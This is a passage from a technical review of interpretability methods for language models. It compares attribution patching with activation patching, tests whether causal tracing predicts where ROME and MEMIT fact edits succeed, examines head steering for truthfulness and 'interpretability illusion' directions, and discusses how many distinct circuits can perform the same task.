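| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, ignoring the sign | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Scoring sets of heads did barely better than exact patching of single heads. Tuning JuntaLearner separately for each task raised its scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but the researchers chose the settings using those same scores, so the improvement is probably overstated. Using witnesses lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, even though the motivating example comes from GPT-2. Starting with large sets worked better than training on single heads throughout. Heads clearly interact in these models, but on these tasks the interactions did not often change which heads belong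 near the top of the ranking. JuntaLearner's practical advantage was speed on the largest model, where it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97. It was slower than exact patching on the smaller models.

Attribution patching came fairly close to exact patching when the researchers kept the sign of each effect. Some heads work against a behaviour, so patching them strengthens it. Ranking by absolute size puts those heads near the top alongside heads that support the behaviour. Gradient importance as Ye measures it also can't distinguish the two kinds of head, because the size of a gradient is never negative.

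Averaging the gradients along the path between the two prompts, which had helped recover circuits in GPT-2, made the rankings worse here. In Qwen, the averaged gradients tended to select the same heads for different tasks, with an average overlap of 0.28 compared with 0.12 for exact patching. For three of the five tasks, patching those heads did more harm to the other tasks than to the intended one. A developer who wants to change one behaviour should therefore check what else the selected heads do.

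### Do gradient estimates agree with patching elsewhere?

Tests in other language models gave similar results. Zhang and Wang compared the two rankings of attention heads using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that usually gives smaller values than Spearman's. It ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B on factual recall. In GPT-2, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads for the task of choosing the right name. Attribution patching can rank heads usefully even when its estimates of their individual effects are far off. In Gemma, the average error on the five most important heads was 52% of the range of true effects.

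The evidence from multimodal models is less consistent. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* tested two robot-control models and found that attribution patching matched activation patching almost perfectly in GR00T N1.7 but not at all in π0.5. Much of the mismatch in π0.5 came from instructions with a reversed direction, such as "left" changed to "right". Attribution patching predicted that these reversals would have the largest positive effect of any change to the instruction, but activation patching showed a negative effect. Excluding them raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which could still be due to chance. The study compared whole layers, so it does not show how well attribution patching ranks individual heads in either model.

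Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) report in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* that two versions of attribution patching pick out largely the same heads in models that process images and text. One version takes the gradient on the original input and the other on an input with the image content removed. In three examples, the two versions shared two, two and one of their top three heads. This suggests that the choice of input often matters little, but both versions could make the same mistakes, so their agreement is not evidence that either matches actual patching.

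Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, studied conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that asks for English and a user who asks for French. They looked for heads through which the user's instruction influenced the first word of the reply more than the system's did. In those heads, they strengthened the vectors from the system's instruction and weakened those from the user's. They selected heads either by direct logit attribution, which counts only what a head adds directly to a word's final score, or by multiplying activations by gradients, which also captures effects through later layers.

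| Heads changed in Llama-3.1-8B | Replies that follow the system instruction | Replies that collapse into repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by direct attribution | 79–86% | 0.02% |
| Selected by gradient × activation | 79–86% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 81–86% | 0.29% |
| Random half | 59–69% | 0.35% |
| Heads that direct attribution did not select | 5–16% | 0.38% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the two methods find essentially the same heads, but they do not report how many heads the two selections share. Similar success rates can't establish that the heads are the same, because changing every head works about as well. The low rate of repetition does suggest that the gradient method selected a suitable group rather than nearly every head.

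A ranking that agrees with direct attribution may still disagree with a causal test. *reward-lens* (2026) compared direct attribution with patching for 64 components in reward models, which score answers for use in training. Across six comparisons, each based on one pair of answers, no rank correlation was above 0.3, and the only two that were statistically significant were negative. Late MLP layers had the largest direct contributions but almost no effect under patching. Steering is the better evidence in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, because changing the heads that the gradient method selected did change the behaviour.

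### Which gradient measures track causal importance?

Attribution patching is the best supported of the gradient measures. For attention heads in language models, tested on pairs of similar prompts, it usually gives a good shortlist if the sign of each score is kept. Its estimates of effect size are less dependable, especially for factual recall, and it can fail completely in a new model, as it did in π0.5. Patching the top candidates directly takes little compute and shows whether the estimates hold for them.

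The evidence that the size of the weight gradient tracks causal importance is much weaker. In Ye's small models, it did so for reversing lists, but only loosely for sorting them. Ye did not test pretrained language models, or the product of weight and gradient. For now, a large weight gradient is a reason to expect that training will change a component quickly, but not that the component causes the behaviour.

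A low score from single ablation also needs a check. If several components score near zero when removed one at a time, they may be unimportant or redundant. Removing them all together, and comparing the effect with that of removing a random group of the same size, would show which.

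## Does finding where a fact is recalled show where to edit it?

Researchers have used facts for the closest tests of whether causal importance predicts where an edit will work. Facts suit these tests because an edit has a clear goal, such as making the model say the Space Needle is in Paris, and causal tracing can measure how much each layer matters for recalling the same fact.

### From tracing to ROME

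Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of 27.0%, which fell to 8.5% when they added noise to the subject's name. Restoring clean activations at either of two places recovered much of the lost probability. One was the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, such as the "le" at the end of "Space Needle".

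At the subject's last token, restoring ten neighbouring MLP layers raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLP layers take in a subject and add facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention heads in later layers copy the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

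If MLP weights store the fact, rewriting those weights should change it. The researchers tested this with an editor they named ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a lookup table. A key (a vector that identifies the subject) goes in, and a value (a vector that carries facts about the subject) comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME changes $W$ in one layer:

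1. Find the key. ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", records the vector that enters $W$ at the last subject token, and averages the results to get $k_*$.
2. Find the new value. With the weights frozen, gradient descent searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
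3. Write the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that the layer meets in ordinary text, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia. If $k_*$ enters the new matrix, the fraction cancels and exactly $v_*$ comes out. If some other key $k$ enters, the output moves by $v_* - Wk_*$ multiplied by

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

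If this ratio is 0.02 for the Eiffel Tower, the Eiffel Tower's value receives 2% of the change. Of all matrices that return $v_*$ for the Space Needle, this one makes the smallest change to the values returned for the stored keys. The update has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false statements for an editing method to insert. The first two columns of the GPT-2 XL results below give the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The third gives the percentage in which it still preferred the old answer for a similar subject that the edit should not have affected.

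| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

Knowledge Neurons, an earlier method, selects neurons by a gradient-based score and adds word vectors to their weights. It barely changed the model's answers. This failure does not show that the score identified the wrong neurons, because the method differs from ROME in both where and how it edits the weights.

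Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18 at the last subject token, close to where the tracing effects had peaked. The researchers took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. Their later method, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several neighbouring MLP layers. With four layers, the first makes a quarter of the change, the second makes a third of what remains, the third makes half of what then remains, and the fourth makes the rest.

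### Testing the link one fact at a time

In GPT-2 XL, the tracing and editing results agree when averaged over facts. This suggests that the middle layers are a good region to edit for most facts, but it doesn't show that a developer should edit each fact where its own trace peaks, such as layer 3 for one fact and layer 18 for another. Hase and colleagues tested this in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, using 652 CounterFact facts that the model could already recall. One of the edits changes the model's location for the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden.

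The tracing effects peaked in different layers for different facts. Many peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, even though ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J in layers 4–9 and work well there. To test whether tracing predicts where an edit works, the researchers compared two numbers for each fact at each layer they edited.

The first was the tracing effect. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at one token, calculated how much of the lost probability came back, and took the largest value for any token. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The second was the rewrite score, which measures how much of the possible improvement an edit achieved:

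$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. They ran ROME separately at nine layers, including the first, the last and layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were no easier to edit there, so tracing was not a good guide to where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most others. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

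The choice of layer needs less precision than the figure of 94.7% suggests. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every edited layer except the last, so most of the variation must lie between the last layer and the others. ROME probably fails there because it writes the new fact at the subject's position, and after the last layer no attention heads remain to carry it to the end of the prompt. Scores at the other layers were so close to the maximum that tracing had little variation left to explain.

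Other results from the same experiment avoid this ceiling. Success on paraphrases varied much more, and the choice of layer explained 27.9% of that variation. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. When the researchers fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 75.8%. For an overall score that averaged success on the prompt, on paraphrases and on similar subjects, the relationship with the tracing effect was slightly negative at most layers.

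Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing might fail to predict where edits work because the model spreads each fact over so many layers that an edit anywhere hits part of it. They picked out 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, but tracing still added only 0.2 percentage points to the variance explained. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a form of zero ablation in place of causal tracing, so the failure is not specific to one model or one way of measuring causal importance.

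### Making the edit resemble the trace

Causal tracing starts from a prompt with a noisy subject and restores the true answer, while a standard edit starts from a clean prompt and inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the editing task to reduce these differences, and tried each with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The last column of the table below shows how much of the variance in rewrite scores tracing explained beyond what the layer alone explained, using the largest value among the four methods.

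| Task | Prompt | Goal of the edit | Largest addition from tracing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the standard task) | Clean | Raise the probability of a false answer, "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Raise the probability of the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Lower the probability of "Spain" | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Raise the probability of "Spain" | 1.1 |
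| Fact forcing | Noisy subject | Raise the probability of "Spain" | 3.2 |

The fact erasure result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that one should edit a fact where it is located. A developer who wants to remove a fact has the clearest reason to look for its location, yet tracing hardly helped identify where to edit.

Fact forcing came closest to restoring the link. With fine-tuning of five layers, tracing raised the explained variance from 63.4% to 66.6%. The researchers attribute the increase to the noisy prompt, because changing only the target answer, or only whether the edit raised or lowered its probability, had not produced the same effect. But users don't send prompts with noise added to the subject's vector, so the task has little practical use. Even for this task, a developer would get better results by always editing the same early-to-middle layer than by using the traces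 to choose one.

The noise may matter because it removes the fact from the residual stream. An edit on a noisy prompt has to supply the missing information, just as restoring a clean activation does. On a clean prompt, the other layers still supply "Spain", so an edit that inserts "Sweden" has to overcome them.

### Why would an edit work where the trace is weak?

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from others. An edit to a layer that previously had nothing to do with the fact can succeed by leaving the contribution to "Seattle" in place and adding a larger one to "Paris", and the residual stream carries both to later layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that the middle layers are interchangeable. It is somewhat puzzling, because swapping a transformer's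 layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the stream.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, give an example that fits this explanation. They used GPT-2 XL's final matrix to convert the residual stream at each layer into a ranking of likely next words. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the word "South", for South Africa, reached the top of the ranking at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was at the top by layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored fact, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. Editing at layer 7, which causal tracing would have selected, gave similar results, though this example covers only one fact.

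How well information carries forward also depends on depth. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added vectors to the residual stream of a 12-layer model and measured how much of their direction survived to the output. About a tenth survived for vectors added before the second layer, and up to eight tenths for those added in the last third. An effect of depth like this could help explain why the choice of layer matters more than the trace of a particular fact. But it can't be the main explanation for ROME's results, because ROME worked at the first layer of GPT-J and failed at the last. ROME doesn't need the vector to survive unchanged, because it searches for one that the later layers will turn into the right answer.

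The traces themselves may also be unstable. Benz and colleagues traced the location of the Eiffel Tower using three phrasings:

| Prompt | Layer where the tracing effect peaked |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

Rephrasing the prompt about the Space Needle moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. An edit should work for every phrasing, so a developer who traces only one prompt could choose a layer that suits that prompt but not the others. But these are a few hand-picked cases, and the peaks all lie in the same broad region of a 48-layer model. Benz and colleagues say the variation needs a proper study.

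Unstable traces could explain part of the weak relationship between tracing and success on paraphrases. They can't explain the weak relationship with the rewrite score, because Hase and colleagues calculated that score on the same prompt they traced. The override explanation covers both results, though no one has tested it across many facts.

### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank positions, predicts all of them, fills in some, and repeats until none are left. Each prediction can use text on both sides of its position. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, asked whether locating and editing facts works in such models. They mainly studied LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights, and Dream, which has 7 billion.

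They located facts by causal tracing, by setting the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers to zero (a knockout), and by multiplying each MLP layer's activations by the gradients with respect to those activations. The last method is closer to attribution patching than to the weight-gradient score that Ye tested. For comparison, they moved a MEMIT edit through the model four layers at a time and recorded how often it worked. The table gives the rank correlations between the resulting profiles.

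| Comparison across layers | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and activation × gradient | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and edit success | 0.98 | 0.33 |

All three methods of locating facts pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. The high correlations between their results slightly overstate their agreement, because each method averaged over windows of ten layers. Neighbouring windows share nine layers, which smooths each method's results across layers and makes high correlations more likely.

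In LLaDA, edits also worked best where the tracing effects were largest. In Dream, the tracing effects declined after the early-to-middle layers, but edits continued to work well across a much wider range. Park and Jo chose to edit layers 4–7 in both models, based on how well edits worked and carried over to paraphrases. The tracing effects were large in those layers, so relying on tracing need not have led a developer to a bad layer in Dream, but the developer would have wrongly concluded that later layers were poor places to edit.

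Dream's wide range doesn't seem to come from facts being spread more widely through it, either. At every level of confidence in the answer, restoring the best layer recovered more of the lost probability in Dream than in LLaDA, which suggests that recall is more concentrated in Dream. Like the small set of concentrated facts in GPT-J, this is evidence against the idea that edits work in many places because the fact is already in many places.

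The correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA is compatible with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J because the studies made different comparisons. Park and Jo compared average profiles across layers, as Meng and colleagues had done, whereas Hase and colleagues tested whether differences between individual facts predict differences in edit success. Tracing can identify a good region to edit for the average fact without identifying the best layer for any particular fact.

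In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, tracing effects peaked at the first token of the subject, but edits there worked 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token.

An edit at a well-chosen location can still fail because of how the editor finds the new value. Edits to LLaDA worked 92% of the time when the new answer was one token long, but only 27% of the time when it was four tokens long. In LLaMA, a comparable left-to-right model, the rate fell only from 98% to 89%. MEMIT, the editing method, had optimised the edit for an entirely blank answer, but LLaDA fills in an answer gradually, so it also has to continue from partly completed ones. When Park and Jo included partly completed answers in the optimisation and edited the same layers, success on four-token answers rose to 73%. Part of the gain came from running the optimisation for longer, but the longer run on blank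 answers alone reached only 39%.

### Choosing a layer in practice

Average causal traces do seem to be a better guide to where to edit than some alternatives. Chun and Hur, in *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, compared causal tracing with integrated gradients, which average a neuron's gradient as its activation rises from zero to its normal value and multiply the result by that activation. In GPT-2 XL, integrated gradients pointed to layer 1 and causal tracing pointed to layer 17. ROME edits succeeded 65.6% of the time at layer 1 and 99.9% at layer 17. MEMIT edits succeeded 48.3% of the time at layers 1–5 and 64.4% at layers 13–17.

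Chun and Hur conclude that integrated gradients better preserve unrelated knowledge, but this was true only for MEMIT, where the score for preserving unrelated facts was 88.0 with integrated gradients and 81.9 with tracing. With ROME, the score was 56.9 with integrated gradients and 67.8 with tracing, so the layer that tracing favoured was better on that measure too. The experiment compared only two locations for each editor, so other layers might have worked as well as layer 17. It also can't show that gradients are poor guides in general, because activation × gradient closely matched tracing in the diffusion models.

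Results are mixed for models that handle sound or images. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects gave better edits. In the audio part of the model, for instance, tracing effects were larger at the first word of the subject than at the last, and edits based on the first word scored higher. This evidence again compares averages across a small number of settings.

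*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a smaller benefit in Gemma 3. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers selected by tracing and 94.8% of the time in the last three layers. Tracing raised a finer-grained generalization score from 70.9 to 75.0 but lowered the corresponding score for preserving other knowledge from 19.8 to 17.4. A faster method that selected layers separately for each input raised the success rate to 96.0%, although the main generalization score fell from 93.3 to 91.1. Choosing layers for each input may therefore help a little, even if causal tracing is the wrong way to choose them.

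These experiments refute the assumption that a fact is easiest to edit in the layers where its own tracing effect is largest, at least for short factual prompts in the models that Hase and colleagues tested, which had at most 6 billion weights. They do not refute the finding that middle MLP layers help to recall facts. Average traces can also still be useful, since they first led researchers to the last subject token, which has proved a good place to edit in most of these models.

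It makes sense to use tracing to narrow the search, then test actual edits. In Gemma-2-2B, where tracing suggested layers 3–10, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compared eight candidate ranges by making the same 1,000 edits in each. Park and Jo also chose their layers by measuring edit success. Testing edits this way takes more compute than tracing, but it directly measures how well they work.

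## Does a successful edit show that the edited part caused the behaviour?

Hase and colleagues found that ROME can insert a new fact at a layer where the old fact's trace is weak. A successful edit is therefore doubtful evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Wang and Veitch tested the same inference on truthfulness, where the evidence from editing at first looked unusually strong.

### Steering sixteen heads

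They began with inference-time intervention, an existing method that makes a model more truthful by changing the output of a few attention heads while it writes. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which has 817 that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each comes with several true and false answers.

To choose the heads, the researchers fed the model questions followed by true or false answers and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from this output whether the answer was true. They kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. To edit a head, they subtracted its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones, then added a multiple of the difference to its output each time the model wrote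 a token.

Two other language models scored the replies for truthfulness and informativeness. Wang and Veitch multiplied the two average scores, so a model could not do well by refusing to answer. They repeated the procedure on 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering the probed heads worked far better, by a margin that chance would produce about once in 60 million tries, and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect. Earlier work had also found that steering all the heads made the model no more truthful than steering the selected 16. These results suggested that the 16 heads had a special role in truthfulness.

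### Searching for the best edit

A steering vector is only one of many possible edits to a head. Wang and Veitch wanted to compare the best edit at each location, so they used training to search for it. They paired each true answer $y^+$ to a question $x$ with a false one $y^-$ and used IPO, a preference objective related to DPO. If $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ the edited model's, the edit has improved the true answer relative to the false one by

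$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}$$

and training minimises $(h - 1/2\tau)^2$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target for $h$ is 5, so the true answer should become about 148 times more likely relative to the false one. Because the target is finite, training has no reason to push the probabilities further apart once it gets there.

The edit itself is a rank-one LoRA. Let $o$ be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one long vector, and $W$ the matrix that writes them to the residual stream $r$. The edited stream is

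$$r' = r + \langle a, o\rangle\, W b$$

The researchers trained $a$ and $b$. The vector $b$ acts like a steering vector, and $\langle a, o\rangle$ sets its strength at each token. To confine the edit to certain heads, they fixed the entries of $b$ for all other heads at zero.

They first trained the edit on all heads at once, as a benchmark for the best achievable result. They call this fine-tuning the entire model, although it makes only a rank-one change to each layer's $W$ and doesn't change the MLP layers. This edit gave a nearly ideal combination of truthfulness and informativeness, much better than steering had. Optimised edits at the 16 probed heads did about as well as the benchmark. But in many cases, optimised edits at the random heads where steering had failed did too.

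Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched the benchmark, and none of the five had an accurate probe. This largely explains the result for sets of 16, because if 5 in 24 heads are each sufficient, a random set of 16 has a 98% chance of containing at least one. The same proportion would give the whole model about 200 such heads, though a sample of 24 is compatible with anything from about 100 to 400. The choice of head still made some difference, since the other 19 fell short, but probe accuracy did not predict which heads would work.

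These edits restrict only $b$, which determines where the edit writes, so $a$ can still read the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at one head may therefore use information from the other heads, which is another reason not to conclude that the behaviour is located in that head.

### Why a weak edit can make a location look special

The probe and the steering vector both depend on how a head's output differs between true and false answers. The larger and more consistent this difference is, the more accurate the probe and the less noisy the steering vector computed from the averages. This kind of steering is therefore most likely to work on the heads that pass the probing stage, whatever those heads normally do.

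Suppose that pushing one head's output in a certain direction would lead later layers to produce truthful answers, but the head's normal output never varies in that direction. Steering would miss this direction because the steering vector comes only from differences that already exist in the head's output, while training would find it because the edit is optimized for its effect on the answer. Wang and Veitch conclude that the probed heads' advantage under steering came from weak edits and the choice of metric.

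The probed heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model gives to the true and false answers supplied with each question. A model can rank a true answer above a false one and still write something else, because both may be unlikely replies, so these heads may matter more for how the model ranks given answers than for what it writes. Wang and Veitch caution that even this advantage is not rigorous evidence of localization.

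The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, and the training and test questions come from the same dataset. It includes no ablations, so the probed heads may well contribute to truthfulness in the unedited model. One counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit can't establish localization by itself, but we can't estimate from it how often that inference is wrong.

### Activating a dormant pathway

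*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives one explanation of how an edit can work in a component that normally has no part in the behaviour. The paper studies patches that replace an activation along only one direction. Its example is a network that copies a number from input to output through three hidden units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
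| Weight on the output | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Activations for input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations for input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is normally always zero. Only unit 3 passes the input number to the output. The sum of units 1 and 2 is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, and the patch raises the first run's sum to 5 by adding 2 to each unit. The sums differ only because unit 1 differs, but the patch also makes unit 2 nonzero, so the output becomes 5, as if the patch had changed unit 3.

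MLP layers have many dimensions that allow this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues had the model complete a sentence with the right name. They trained a direction to carry information about which name came first, both in one MLP layer and, for comparison, in the residual stream just after it. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong one.

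| What the patch replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP layer, patching one direction had a large effect, but patching the whole layer did not change the output as intended. Most of the single direction's effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the part of that direction that can't influence the output. In the residual stream the three results roughly agree, as expected if the model uses the information there. The researchers also found effective directions in the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random matrices, so those edits can't depend on anything the layer had learned.

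Makelov and colleagues connect this to fact editing. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate a ROME edit by changing the activation along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, almost none of the effect remained. They suggest this is why ROME works in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. They applied it to unit 3 of the small network, the path the number really takes. After they removed the disconnected part, the patch raised the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. That figure depends on the length of the remaining direction. Makelov and colleagues define patches with directions of length one, and rescaling the remaining direction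 to that length raises the output to 5 again. But rescaling does the same for the misleading direction, so the test can't separate the two in this network, and the evidence has to come from the real model.

Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half the preference is still a lot for one component, since several components share the task. Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments on facts, which trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may not work for others. This limits what those experiments show about how GPT-2 recalls facts in general. It matters less for editing, because ROME also fits its new value to one fact at a time.

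Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common, and they reproduced the contrast between the MLP layer and the residual stream. They reject the word "illusion" and consider the directions a real feature of how networks represent information. On either view, an edit along one direction can succeed in a component that as a whole contributes almost nothing to the behaviour.

### Several circuits for one task

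Ablation and circuit discovery don't always give a unique answer either, though they may seem a firmer basis for localization because they examine what the unedited model does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found many circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several incompatible interpretations of the same circuit.

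Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small with a method that deliberately searches for different circuits:

1. Give every connection between components an adjustable number that determines whether to keep it.
2. Freeze the model's weights and train these numbers so that a small set of connections performs the task when all the others carry zeros, and the discarded connections can't perform it by themselves.
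3. Run the search again with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits.

On the name task, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that always preferred the right name. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in at least one of them. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, with accuracies from 91% to 100%. When the researchers found 20 circuits for the name task, only 11 connections appeared in all of them, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one.

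The circuits seem to have more in common than Chen and colleagues claim. They say that the overlaps are close to chance and that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, and the first two circuits shared twice as many, despite the penalty. The 11 shared connections alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them gave it 86.7% of the time. When the researchers excluded those three from the search, they could no longer find a circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

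The paper's response is that no single connection is indispensable. Removing any one of the three from the full model lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. But removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so removing them one at a time hides a strong dependence. Chen and colleagues did find good circuits without the three connections when they split the task by the order of the names. The model therefore has several ways to do the task, but they aren't all equally independent.

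The number of different circuits also depends on how much a circuit has to reproduce. With another discovery method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

Circuits with different connections may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the words were. The average overlap between circuits ranged from 37% to 79%, depending on the model. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges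 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns different samples of one mechanism. Their tests could have detected separate mechanisms, because the same tests did so in small transformers trained to switch between two rules.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the method instead of the words, running 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings on GPT-2 small's name task. Of these, 7,561 gave a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections, and the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated. About 48% of the circuits pointed mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones.

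The overlap is low partly because the circuits varied in size, from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections can't overlap by more than 5% with one of 200, even if the larger circuit contains it. Among circuits of equal size, Mahale found that 27% of pairs differed in which layers mattered most, compared with 38% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore provide information about location, but a researcher who reports only one may be reporting a result of the settings.

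### Evidence for a claim about location

The evidence a researcher needs depends on what "located here" means.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| An edit here can change the behaviour | The edit works on new inputs |
| This is a better place to edit than others | The best edit found here beats the best edits found at random locations of the same size |
| The unedited model relies on this component | Ablating or patching the whole component changes the behaviour |
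| Only this component can produce the behaviour | Searches that exclude it find no working alternative |

Random locations are a fair comparison only if the researcher searches equally hard for a good edit at each location. Wang and Veitch used a random control from the beginning, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it until they replaced steering with training. The same requirement applies to comparisons between training selected components and training random ones.

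Ablation needs a further control because a component can matter without carrying information specific to the question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small Qwen model multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question.

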